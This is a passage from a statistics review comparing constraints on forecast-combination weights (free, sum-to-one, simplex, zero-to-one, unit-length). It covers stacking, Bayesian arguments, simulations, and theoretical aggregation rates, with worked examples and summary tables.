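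The fourth row shows the opposite case. Fifteen models built from the same four variables are nearly collinear, and the ideal weights, 1 on the true model and 0 on the rest, lie on the simplex. Free weights nearly double the error. Trimming after estimation is far worse, which is another reason to impose the constraint during estimation.

In the second row, free weights have higher error than simplex weights even though none of the models is right. Clarke chose those models to bracket the truth, so an average of them should come close to it. The lack of a true model is therefore not enough to justify dropping the constraint. Whether to drop it depends on whether each model captures a different part of the truth, so that the forecasts need adding, or approximates all of it, so that they need averaging. In four further experiments, Clarke rescaled the missing term so that it varied as much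 as the others, and the two versions that allow negative weights never had the lowest error.

### The Bayesian case for free weights

Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, start from the theory of decisions. A Bayesian who must predict the next outcome $y_{\text{new}}$ chooses the weights with the lowest expected loss, given the data $y$. They prove that, for any fixed real weights,

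$$\int \Big(y_{\text{new}} - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k\Big)^2 p(y_{\text{new}} \mid y)\,dy_{\text{new}} \;-\; \frac1T\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\Big)^2 \;\to\; 0$$

as the number of observations $T$ grows. The first term is the expected loss and the second is the average squared error on held-out data, which stacking minimises. Stacking weights are therefore approximately the Bayesian choice in large samples. Le and Clarke prove similar results for absolute error and for the log score, which rewards a forecast distribution for giving the actual outcome a high density.

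On this view, a weight is part of a decision about what to predict, not a belief that a model is true, so it need not behave like a probability. The result applies when a true model exists but nobody can write it down or use it. Le and Clarke don't claim the limit for problems where nobody can even conceive of a true model.

The argument has two weaknesses. The distribution $p(y_{\text{new}} \mid y)$ is itself an average over the listed models, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that none of them is true. More importantly, the theorem allows free weights but gives no reason to prefer them.

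Le and Clarke argue that allowing negative weights "can only result in better predictions", because a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. As the sales example showed, that holds for the data used to estimate the weights but not for new data. Stacking does not remove the problem, because holding out an observation stops the models from fitting it, but the regression still chooses the weights to fit all the held-out outcomes. With five models and 1,000 observations, estimating the weights without constraints adds only about 0.5% to the MSFE, so Le and Clarke's advice is reasonable in that case, but it is bad advice with 20 models and 40 observations.

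### Weights that sum to another number

Without any constraint the weights have the closed form

$$\hat w = T_f^{-1}c, \qquad (T_f)_{jk} = \sum_i \hat f_j^{(-i)}(x_i)\,\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i), \qquad c_j = \sum_i y_i\,\hat f_j^{(-i)}(x_i),$$

which is ordinary least squares on the held-out predictions. Le and Clarke also allow the weights to sum to any chosen number $m$. Their solution is proportional to $U^{-1}\mathbf 1$, rescaled to sum to $m$, with

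$$U_{jk} = \sum_i \Big(\frac{y_i}{m} - \hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\Big)\hat f_j^{(-i)}(x_i) - \sum_i \Big(y_i - \hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\Big)y_i .$$

When $m = 1$, $U$ is the negative of the matrix of summed squares and products of the errors, and the formula gives the Bates–Granger weights. For other values of $m$, the formula gives the same weights as the earlier one that turns free weights into sum-to-one weights, with $T_f = F'F$ and the 1 in the numerator of $\kappa$ replaced by $m$.

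They motivate the rule with an example from Merlise Clyde, in which each model uses one of two unrelated variables, like the earlier forecasters who each held part of the information. The right weights are again 1 and 1, so $m = 2$, and the sum-to-one constraint halves the prediction.

When the forecasts are similar, the weights are very sensitive to $m$. In the sales example, $m = 1$ gives weights of 0.69 and 0.31 on forecasts A and B. With $m = 1.1$ they become −0.21 and 1.31, and with $m = 0.9$ they are 1.59 and −0.69. The forecasts average about 23, so adding 0.1 to the sum of the weights raises the combination by about 2.3. The regression offsets this increase by shifting weight from A to B, and the shift is large because the gap between the two forecasts is small.

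It is also unclear how to choose $m$. Le and Clarke note that the $m$ that minimizes error on the estimation data is the sum of the free weights, so choosing it that way reproduces the free weights. The rule leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate only if the forecaster has a reason from outside those data to use a particular $m$.

### Why only the span matters, and what collinearity still does

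Le and Clarke also prove that, with free weights, the minimum stacking error depends only on the span of the predictors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. In the sales example, the free combination is 0.52 times A plus 0.50 times B. If the analyst instead stacks the average and the difference of A and B, the result is 1.02 times the average plus 0.006 times the difference, which is the same prediction. Dropping a predictor that is not a combination of the others can never lower the minimum. Le and Clarke conclude that Breiman's advice to stack models that are as different as possible is only partly right, because the models should be linearly independent but making them uncorrelated as well does not help.

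When the weights must sum to one, the error no longer depends only on the span of the predictors. A single predictor must then have a weight of one, so doubling it changes the error although the span stays the same. Le and Clarke say that the result still holds when the weights must only be nonnegative, since the analyst can flip the sign of a predictor that would get a negative weight. But flipping the sign changes the list of predictors. A predictor $f$ and its negative $-f$ have the same span, but a nonnegative weight can produce $2f$ only from $f$. The preprint *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) correctly limits the result to unconstrained weights.

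The span result fits the earlier finding that collinearity makes the weights unstable but does not make the combination worse under stable conditions. Two similar forecasts contain the same information as their average and difference, which are uncorrelated. But the result concerns the fit to past data, so it does not account for the error added by estimating each weight or the risk that the forecasts will later diverge.

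Suppose two forecasts have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.999, and the best combination has an error variance of 1. With 40 periods, $T_f$ has eigenvalues of about 80 and 0.04, and each free weight has a standard error of 3.5. Estimating the weights still adds only about 0.05 to the MSFE, as it would at any correlation. But if the correlation falls to 0.95 after estimation, the variance of the gap between the forecasts rises from 0.002 to 0.1. The error in the weights then adds about 1.25, which more than doubles the MSFE. Simplex weights would add at most 0.1, because no simplex weight can be wrong by more than one.

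Stacking alone produces a mild form of this problem, because the weights are estimated from held-out predictions but applied to models refitted to all the data. If one predictor is an exact combination of the others, $T_f$ has no inverse, so the closed form cannot be computed.

### Building the list from bootstrap samples

Le and Clarke's own protection against collinearity is to control which predictors go on the list. They build the predictors from the data, one explanatory variable at a time:

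1. Draw bootstrap samples, which are random samples from the data with replacement, and fit a smooth curve to each. The main method is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the outcome at a point by averaging the outcomes observed nearby.
2. If two curves nearly coincide, reject one and draw another, until there are enough distinct curves.
3. Turn the curves into components that are uncorrelated with one another.
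4. Choose how many components to keep by putting the data in many random orders and predicting each observation from the ones before it.
5. Keep the components that contribute most to a curve fitted to all the data, and stack them.

The result is one predictor per explanatory variable, and Le and Clarke then stack these. The weights are unconstrained, but rejecting near-duplicates and limiting the number of components provide much of the regularisation that constraints provide elsewhere.

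The first test predicts the area burned in forest fires from eight variables, using 267 fires for fitting and 250 for testing. Le and Clarke treat this as a problem with a true but hopelessly complex model. The procedure kept between 7 and 15 components per variable. The second test predicts soil moisture near Waco, Nebraska, from six variables such as location, elevation and electrical resistivity. They regard this as a problem with no conceivable true model. They used 517 of the 18,973 observations, with the same split, and the procedure kept between 7 and 12 components.

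In both cases the test error was lowest when the final weights summed to about one. Le and Clarke take this as a sign that the sum-to-one rule emerges naturally when predictions are good. A simpler explanation is also likely. These final regressions have no constant, which pushes the sum towards one when the predictors are roughly unbiased. In the preprint, which used a different setup for the forest-fire test, the best sums were 0.91 with Nadaraya–Watson curves and 1.28 with curves from a Gaussian process (another smoothing method).

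These examples are weak evidence for free weights. The plots show how the test error varies with the sum of the weights or of their absolute values, but not how simplex weights or a simple average would have performed. For the forest fire data, Le and Clarke give the best sum of absolute weights as about 2.6 in one passage and 1.2 in another. If the weights sum to one, the first figure implies negative weights totalling −0.8 and the second −0.1.

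### Why mixtures of distributions need the simplex

The constraints can be dropped for point forecasts because any weighted sum of numbers is another number. When forecasters combine probability distributions, they usually use a mixture, which is a weighted sum of the densities. Diebold and colleagues credit Brodie and colleagues (2009) with first recognising that the weights must then be nonnegative and sum to one.

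Without the nonnegativity constraint, a mixture of forecast distributions can assign negative probabilities. For example, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 1 might get weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Combining their means with these weights gives an unremarkable point forecast of −0.5, but the mixture's density is negative for every outcome above 1.6, and the total "probability" of those outcomes is about −5%.

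Negative weights do not always cause this. If both distributions have a mean of 0 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same weights give a valid density. But the forecasts change every period, so weights that give a valid density in one period may not in the next.

The sum-to-one rule is necessary because the total probability must be one. The estimation also breaks down without it. Forecasters usually choose mixture weights to maximise the log score,

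$$\sum_t \log\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_{kt}(y_t)\Big),$$

where $p_{kt}(y_t)$ is the density that forecast $k$ gave to the actual outcome. Multiplying every weight by 10 adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the score in every period, whatever the data are. The score therefore has no maximum, and the weights grow without limit. Squared error has no such problem, because a point forecast ten times too large is a bad forecast.

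Combined distributions thus need the simplex constraint to be valid, though it also regularises the weights. Yao and colleagues add that collinearity is rarely a concern when combining distributions. Their example has eight models that predict normal distributions with means of 1 to 8 and a standard deviation of 1, while the true distribution is normal with mean 3.4. As point forecasts, the models are eight constants, so they are perfectly collinear and even simplex weights are not unique. Weights of 0.6 on the third model and 0.4 on the fourth give 3.4, and so do weights of about 0.66 on the first and 0.34 on the eighth. As mixtures, the first combination has a variance of 1.24 and the second a variance of about 12, so their log scores differ clearly.

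The drawback is that a mixture of the models' distributions cannot add up separate pieces of information. If each model contains one of the variables that determine the outcome, unconstrained weights on the point forecasts can recover the full sum, as in Clyde's example, but a mixture cannot. Yao and colleagues accept this and argue that with a long enough list of models, some mixture should still come close to the truth.

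### Weights that change with conditions

A forecaster can also gain flexibility by letting the weights vary with current conditions while keeping them on the simplex. One model may be better in recessions and another in calm years. In *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, a blog post about his work with Yao, Gelman writes that it should be possible to combine models more adaptively than with fixed weights. *Hierarchical stacking* does this. A standard way to keep such weights on the simplex is to give each model a score that depends on current conditions, exponentiate the scores and divide by their total. Scores of 0 and 1 then give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Each condition adds coefficients to estimate, so this approach needs long records or strong shrinkage.

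## How the choices compare in theory and in simulation

Most studies of combination weights compare one method with the simple average, but Zou and colleagues compare five sets of allowed weights: unrestricted weights, weights that sum to one, weights between zero and one, nonnegative weights that sum to one (the simplex), and weights of unit length. Enlarging the set can bring the weights closer to the best ones but usually makes the estimate more variable. Theory often gives the direction of each effect, but its size depends on the forecasts and the length of the record.

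### Bias and variance

If the expected outcome is always the same weighted sum of the forecasts, with no constant, the free regression is unbiased. The average weights from a constrained regression are roughly the allowed weights closest to the true ones, and narrowing the set of allowed weights cannot reduce that distance. Zou and colleagues conclude that the bias is largest when the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, smaller when only one of these rules applies, and smallest for free weights. Unit-length weights are also at least as biased as free ones. If the expected outcome also includes a constant, only the regression with a constant is unbiased.

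The argument is approximate, and the ordering can fail in a particular period. In an invented example, the true weights are 1.5 and −0.2, and the past forecasts have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation. Ignoring sampling error, the sum-to-one weights are 1.35 and −0.35, and the simplex weights are 1 and 0. If the next forecasts are 2 and 5, the expected outcome is 2. The simplex combination is also 2, but the sum-to-one combination is 0.95. Averaged over many periods, the simplex combination has the larger squared bias, 0.29 against 0.045 if each forecast has variance 1.

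If the true weights lie well inside the simplex, the first four sets all have practically no bias.

The variance has an exact ordering where the weights have a formula. Let $F$ be the table of past forecasts, $f$ the new forecasts and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Given the forecasts, the free combination has variance

$$\sigma^2 f'(F'F)^{-1}f,$$

and requiring the weights to sum to one subtracts

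$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\big(f'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf 1\big)^2}{\mathbf 1'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

Adding a constant to the free regression can only raise the variance. In the sales example, if the forecasts for month six are 24 and 26, the variance is $0.31\sigma^2$ for weights that sum to one, $1.66\sigma^2$ for free weights and $4.30\sigma^2$ for free weights with a constant. If both forecasts are 25, the sum-to-one combination is 25 whatever the weights are, so its variance is zero.

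The simplex weights and the weights between zero and one have no formula, but a geometric argument gives part of their ordering by variance. Constrained least squares picks the allowed combination whose fitted values are closest to those of the free regression. Under both constraints, the allowed fitted values form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never pushes them further apart, so the constrained fits from two samples differ by no more than the free fits do. Constraining the weights therefore cannot raise the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the past periods.

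On this measure, simplex weights vary no more than sum-to-one weights, which vary no more than free weights. Weights restricted to lie between zero and one also vary no more than free weights. The argument doesn't cover unit-length weights, because a circle is not convex.

### Upper bounds on the MSFE

Zou and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the MSFE. Let $\mu$ be the expected outcome, $S$ the number of forecasts and $\|f\|^2$ the sum of their squares. Given the forecasts, the bounds are:

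- infinite for free weights and for weights that sum to one;
- $2\mu^2 + 3S\|f\|^2$ for weights between zero and one;
- $2\mu^2 + 3\|f\|^2$ for simplex weights and unit-length weights.

(The published formulas leave out the variance of the unforecastable noise, which belongs in all of them.)

The simplex bound does not have the factor $S$, but $\|f\|^2$ is a sum over all the forecasts. When the forecasts are of similar size, the simplex bound therefore grows in proportion to their number, and the bound for weights between zero and one grows with the square of their number.

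A method with a higher upper bound can easily have the lower MSFE, especially when the bounds are as loose as these. If the forecasts are 24 and 26 and the expected outcome is 25, the simplex bound is 5,006. Any simplex combination lies between 24 and 26, so it adds at most 1 to the noise variance. Even a forecast of zero would add only 625.

The bounds also treat simplex weights and unit-length weights alike, which is misleading. If 20 forecasts are all 25, every simplex combination is 25, but equal weights of unit length give about 112.

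### Sixteen simulated designs

Zou and colleagues simulate 10,000 observations of an outcome that depends linearly on 42 variables, plus noise with variance 1. The variables are either normal or heavy-tailed (a t distribution with two degrees of freedom), and either uncorrelated or correlated, with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours.

No candidate model contains all the variables. The separate models each use up to four variables and share none. The overlapping models each use three consecutive variables, so neighbouring models share two. They always omit the first two variables, and one version of each list also omits the last two. The formula in the text implies 11 or 10 overlapping models, but the reported percentages of zero weights imply 38 and 36.

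The table gives the MSFE in a test sample for regression weights.

| Variables | Models | Number | Free | Sum to one | Zero to one | Simplex | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Separate | 11 | 1.024 | 1.057 | 1.023 | 6.176 | 3.854 |
| Normal | Separate, last two omitted | 10 | 1.525 | 1.546 | 1.525 | 6.176 | 3.983 |
| Normal | Overlapping | 38 | 1.561 | 1.608 | 1.549 | 6.598 | 2.915 |
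| Normal | Overlapping, last two omitted | 36 | 2.060 | 2.106 | 2.057 | 6.602 | 3.226 |
| Normal, correlated | Separate | 11 | 1.219 | 1.935 | 1.218 | 2.232 | 1.757 |
| Normal, correlated | Separate, last two omitted | 10 | 1.303 | 1.893 | 1.303 | 2.232 | 1.794 |
| Normal, correlated | Overlapping | 38 | 1.285 | 2.592 | 1.304 | 2.261 | 1.690 |
| Normal, correlated | Overlapping, last two omitted | 36 | 1.390 | 2.473 | 1.403 | 2.277 | 1.747 |
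| Heavy-tailed | Separate | 11 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | Separate, last two omitted | 10 | 21.0 | 24.1 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | Overlapping | 38 | 483.1 | 397.0 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | Overlapping, last two omitted | 36 | 217.1 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 25.9 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Separate | 11 | 5.65 | 6.63 | 5.49 | 6.17 | 5.74 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Separate, last two omitted | 10 | 5.62 | 6.10 | 5.55 | 6.17 | 5.63 |
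| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Overlapping | 38 | 60.0 | 153.8 | 5.94 | 6.76 | 6.03 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Overlapping, last two omitted | 36 | 58.0 | 26.8 | 6.11 | 6.76 | 6.24 |

Weights between zero and one have the lowest MSFE, or tie for it, in 13 of the 16 designs. Free weights win in two and unit-length weights in one. The simplex never wins, although its upper bound is lower than the bound for weights between zero and one.

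The designs explain much of this. Each model captures a different part of the outcome, so the forecasts must be added together. With separate models and uncorrelated variables, the best weight on every model is 1, so the 11 weights sum to 11, far outside the simplex. Restricting each weight to between zero and one still allows these ideal weights, so the design strongly favors that constraint.

Sum-to-one weights do nearly as well as free ones in the first row, which is surprising because the ideal sum is 11. Some of the models probably contain almost no useful variables, so their forecasts stay near zero and can take large negative weights with almost no loss of accuracy. When the variables are correlated, even a model without useful variables picks up part of the effects of neighbouring variables, and the sum-to-one constraint reduces accuracy much more.

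With heavy tails and overlapping models, free weights do very badly. In the first such design, their average squared residual was 8.0 on the training data and 483 on the test data, compared with 34.4 and 22.6 for weights between zero and one. Ordinary estimation error cannot explain this, since estimating 38 weights from 10,000 observations should add only about 0.4% to the squared error. More likely, a few extreme observations determined the weights, and the forecasts were far off at other extreme observations in the test sample. All three sets that limit the size of the weights avoided the problem.

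The exact figures for heavy-tailed variables are unreliable, though. A t distribution with two degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so the expected squared error is infinite unless the combination reproduces the true coefficients exactly. One extreme test observation could change the ranking, and Zou and colleagues do not report standard errors or the number of repetitions.

The simplex and the zero-to-one rule also differ in how many forecasts they discard. The simplex gave zero weight to 40–89% of the forecasts, and the zero-to-one rule gave zero weight to 9–75%. With 38 overlapping models and correlated normal variables, the simplex kept 5 models and the zero-to-one rule kept 22.

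Changing the criterion for estimating the weights mattered much less than changing the set. Weights from Mallows' criterion, which adds a penalty for the number of coefficients in each model, gave almost the same results as regression weights. The eigenvector method had the highest MSFE in 11 designs. The simulations do not include the simple average.

The main limitation is the sample size. With normal variables and 10,000 observations, estimation error is tiny, so a constraint can barely reduce it. The sales example is at the other extreme, with five months of data and two similar forecasts far from zero. Predicting each held-out month from the other four gives an MSFE of 2.92 for simplex weights, 4.38 for weights between zero and one, and 5.14 for free weights. Here the upper bounds happen to rank the three choices correctly.

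### Choosing the set from held-out errors

A forecaster could let the data choose the set. Zou and colleagues suggest doing so with conformal prediction intervals, which take their width from errors on held-out data:

1. Split the observations at random into three equal parts.
2. Fit the candidate models to the first part.
3. For each of the five sets, estimate the weights on the second part by least squares.
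4. Calculate the absolute errors of each combination on the third part.
5. For a 90% interval, find the error that about 90% of the others do not exceed. With 100 observations in the third part, this is the 91st smallest.
6. Choose the set for which this error is smallest.

The prediction interval is the combined forecast plus or minus the error from step 5. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, an interval for a set chosen in advance covers a new outcome at least 90% of the time. Choosing the shortest of five intervals weakens that guarantee.

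Zou and colleagues justify the method by showing that a small MSFE guarantees a short interval. The reverse isn't true, because the nine largest of the 100 errors don't affect the interval's length. The method could therefore choose a set whose weights work well in 95 periods and fail badly in five, and rare large failures are a main reason for constraining the weights. Comparing the average squared errors on the third part would be closer to the aim of a small MSFE.

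The choice is also noisy. With 100 held-out observations and normal errors, the length has a standard error of about 9%, against 7% for the root mean squared error. Much of this noise is common to the five sets, but differences of 1 or 2% will still be hard to detect. For time series, the split should be chronological. Zou and colleagues report no simulation of the method.

### The unavoidable cost of estimating the weights

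With unlimited data, theory gives little reason to prefer one set over another. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, prove that an average with simplex weights chosen by Mallows' criterion eventually does at least as well as any of its component models. The essential step in the proof is that the set allows all the weight to go on one model, as all five sets do.

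Results for finite samples are more informative. Statisticians call combining estimates "aggregation", and they compare the error of the combined estimate with that of the best combination in a given set, which only someone who knew the truth could choose. The rate of aggregation is the smallest excess error that any procedure can guarantee in the worst case, ignoring constant factors.

Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007), in *Aggregation for Gaussian regression*, derive these rates for normal noise and fixed inputs, extending results that Tsybakov published in 2003 for random inputs. For $M$ forecasts and $n$ observations, the rates are:

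- $M/n$ for free weights;
- $M/n$ for convex weights if $M \le \sqrt n$, and $\sqrt{\log(1 + M/\sqrt n)/n}$ if $M$ is larger;
- $\log(M)/n$ for choosing the single best forecast.

Here, convex weights are nonnegative and sum to at most one. The rate for free weights matches the earlier result that estimating each weight adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error.

| Observations | Forecasts | Free weights | Convex weights | Single forecast |
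|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.0007 |

With 50 forecasts, convex weights have much less estimation error than free weights when there are 100 observations, and the same estimation error when there are 10,000. A rough calculation shows why the threshold for the number of forecasts $M$ is near $\sqrt n$. If the forecasts are uncorrelated and have the same variance as the noise, each free weight has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. A typical weight on the simplex is $1/M$, which exceeds that standard error when $M$ is below $\sqrt n$. Few estimates then turn negative, so the constraint rarely binds.

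The weights on similar forecasts are estimated less precisely, so the constraint starts to bind with fewer forecasts. With correlations of 0.95, the standard errors are about 4.5 times as large, and the threshold for 10,000 observations falls from 100 forecasts to about 22. The rates do not depend on the correlation because they describe the worst case over all sets of forecasts.

The square root in the second rate comes from an approximation that Bunea and colleagues call the Maurey argument. When the weights of a convex combination sum to one, they can serve as probabilities for drawing $m$ forecasts at random. The expected value of the simple average of the draws is the combination itself, and the mean squared distance between the two is at most $L^2/m$, where $L$ is the largest size a forecast can have. Some simple average of $m$ forecasts is therefore almost as good as the best convex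 combination. Using the data to choose which $m$ to average adds an error of about $(m/n)\log(M/m)$. A larger $m$ reduces the approximation error but increases the selection error. Apart from logarithms, the two errors are equal when $m$ is about $\sqrt n$, and their total is then about $1/\sqrt n$.

In *Aggregation for Gaussian regression*, the guarantee for convex weights has a constant that includes $L^2$, where $L$ is the limit on the size of the forecasts, while the constant for free weights includes only the noise variance. For sales forecasts of about 23 with errors of about 1, $L^2$ would exceed 500. *Linear and convex aggregation of density estimators* finds a similar dependence for combinations of estimated probability densities. If the candidate densities can have arbitrarily high peaks, convex weights have the rate $M/n$ however many candidates there are.

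If the weights sum to exactly one, the approximation error depends only on how much the forecasts disagree, because their common part cancels. Simplex weights therefore perform much better on similar forecasts than the general rate implies. In the earlier case of 20 forecasts with correlations of 0.95 and 40 periods, they add at most 0.05 to the MSFE of the best combination, compared with the 0.19 in the table.

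Bunea and colleagues stress that the rates don't show which choice is better, because each one measures the excess error over a different benchmark. In the first simulated design, the rate is about 0.001 for both free and convex weights, but the best convex combination has an MSFE of about 6, compared with about 1 for the best free combination.

They also show that a forecaster can get the convex rate without restricting the weights to the simplex. Their procedure lets the weights take any value and adds a penalty for each forecast it uses. It nearly achieves all the rates at once, so it does about as well as if the forecaster had known which benchmark to aim for. But the guarantee multiplies the benchmark's error by a factor slightly above one, and the procedure must search every subset of the forecasts.

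A lasso penalty avoids the search, but its guarantee worsens with collinearity. If the forecasts have mean zero, equal variances and a common correlation $\rho$, part of the constant in the lasso guarantee grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)$, a factor that does not appear in the simplex guarantee. This factor is 20 at a correlation of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99.

### When the same data fit the models and the weights

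These rates apply to forecasts that are fixed before the weights are estimated, so a statistician with one dataset would have to hold part of it back for the weights. Peng (2026) proves in *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* that the convex rate stays the same when the same data are used to fit both the models and the weights, which now sum to exactly one. The result covers predictions that are a fixed linear function of the outcomes plus a fixed vector, such as those from least squares and kernel ridge regression, a smoothing method.

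The weights minimise Mallows' criterion over the simplex:

$$\Big\| y - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k \Big\|^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of coefficients in model $k$, or its equivalent for other methods. The second term, like the similar penalty that Chen, Klusowski and Tan use, stops the largest of several nested models from automatically getting all the weight. Peng improves considerably on earlier guarantees for small lists. With 10 models and 10,000 observations, the previous bound for least-squares models was of order $M^2/n$, or 0.01, and the new one is of order $M/n$, or 0.001. The theorem assumes that the noise variance is known.

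Free weights need an extra condition, given by Peng. Nested regressions meet it if each model adds at least about as many variables as there are models. Forty nested regressions that each add one variable would not meet it.

The earlier formula for nested models can give a group of variables a large negative share. Suppose the group is a single useless variable. Noise alone is expected to improve the fit by 1 unit, but by chance the variable may improve it by only 0.01. The combination then includes 1 − 1/0.01 = −99 times the variable's contribution. Simplex weights prevent this by keeping every share between zero and one.

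Weights that only have to lie between zero and one did best in the simulations, but Peng and Bunea and colleagues give no rate for them. We therefore cannot tell from the theory whether dropping the sum-to-one rule while keeping nonnegativity is a good compromise when data are scarce.

### The methods side by side

The next table lists the main methods. Combining methods changes the entries. Adding a constant to a regression helps if the forecasts have a persistent bias.

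| Method | What it forbids | Tuning parameter | When it should do best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | All other weights | None | Short record, forecasts of similar accuracy | Some forecasts are much better, or each holds separate information |
| Inverse-MSFE weights | Negative weights and any use of correlations | None | Accuracy differs, but correlations are hard to estimate | Several near-copies together get too much weight |
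| Free weights | Nothing | None | Long record, few forecasts, separate information | Estimation error with many forecasts, or forecasts that later diverge |
| Sum to one | Any other sum | None | Unbiased forecasts, long record, negative weights useful | Weights can still be huge, and it cannot add separate information |
| Sum to $m$ | Any sum except $m$ | $m$ | Outside knowledge of how far the information overlaps | With similar forecasts, a small error in $m$ shifts the weights greatly |
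| Nonnegative | Negative weights | None | Many similar forecasts whose best weights don't sum to one | Cannot use the gap between forecasts to correct a shared error |
| Zero to one | Negative weights and weights above one | None | Each model holds a separate part of the outcome | The sum can drift, which biases forecasts of a series far from zero |
| Simplex | Negative weights and any sum except one | None | Many similar forecasts, moderate record | The right combination lies outside the range of the forecasts |
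| Negative floor | Weights below $-c$ | $c$ | A few forecasts, one of which exaggerates another's errors | Total negative weight grows with the number of forecasts |
| L1 limit | A large sum of absolute weights | The limit | Many forecasts, some with avoidable shared errors | A short record gives a poor choice of limit |
| Egalitarian ridge | Nothing, but it penalises distance from equal weights | $\lambda$ | Best weights moderately unequal | A heavy penalty hides real differences, and useless forecasts stay in |
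| Egalitarian lasso | Nothing, but it sets small deviations from equality to zero | $\lambda$ | Most forecasts deserve equal weight and a few do not | Large mistaken deviations survive |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | Using the discarded forecasts | Number kept, or penalties | Some forecasts add nothing and the rest are about equal | The selection is unreliable on a short record |
| Simplex with ridge | Same as the simplex | $\lambda$ | Best weights inside the simplex and fairly equal | It pulls good simplex weights towards a worse average |
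| Dirichlet prior | Same as the simplex, and exact zeros if $a > 1$ | $a$ | Every forecast deserves some weight | With $a > 1$, useless forecasts keep some weight |
| Principal components | Weights along the dropped components | Number of components | Near-copies whose useful differences are large | A small dropped component contained the useful information |
| Unit length | Any other sum of squared weights | None | Very different forecasts, with outcomes also measured imprecisely | Similar forecasts cancel along with their errors, or the level is wrong |
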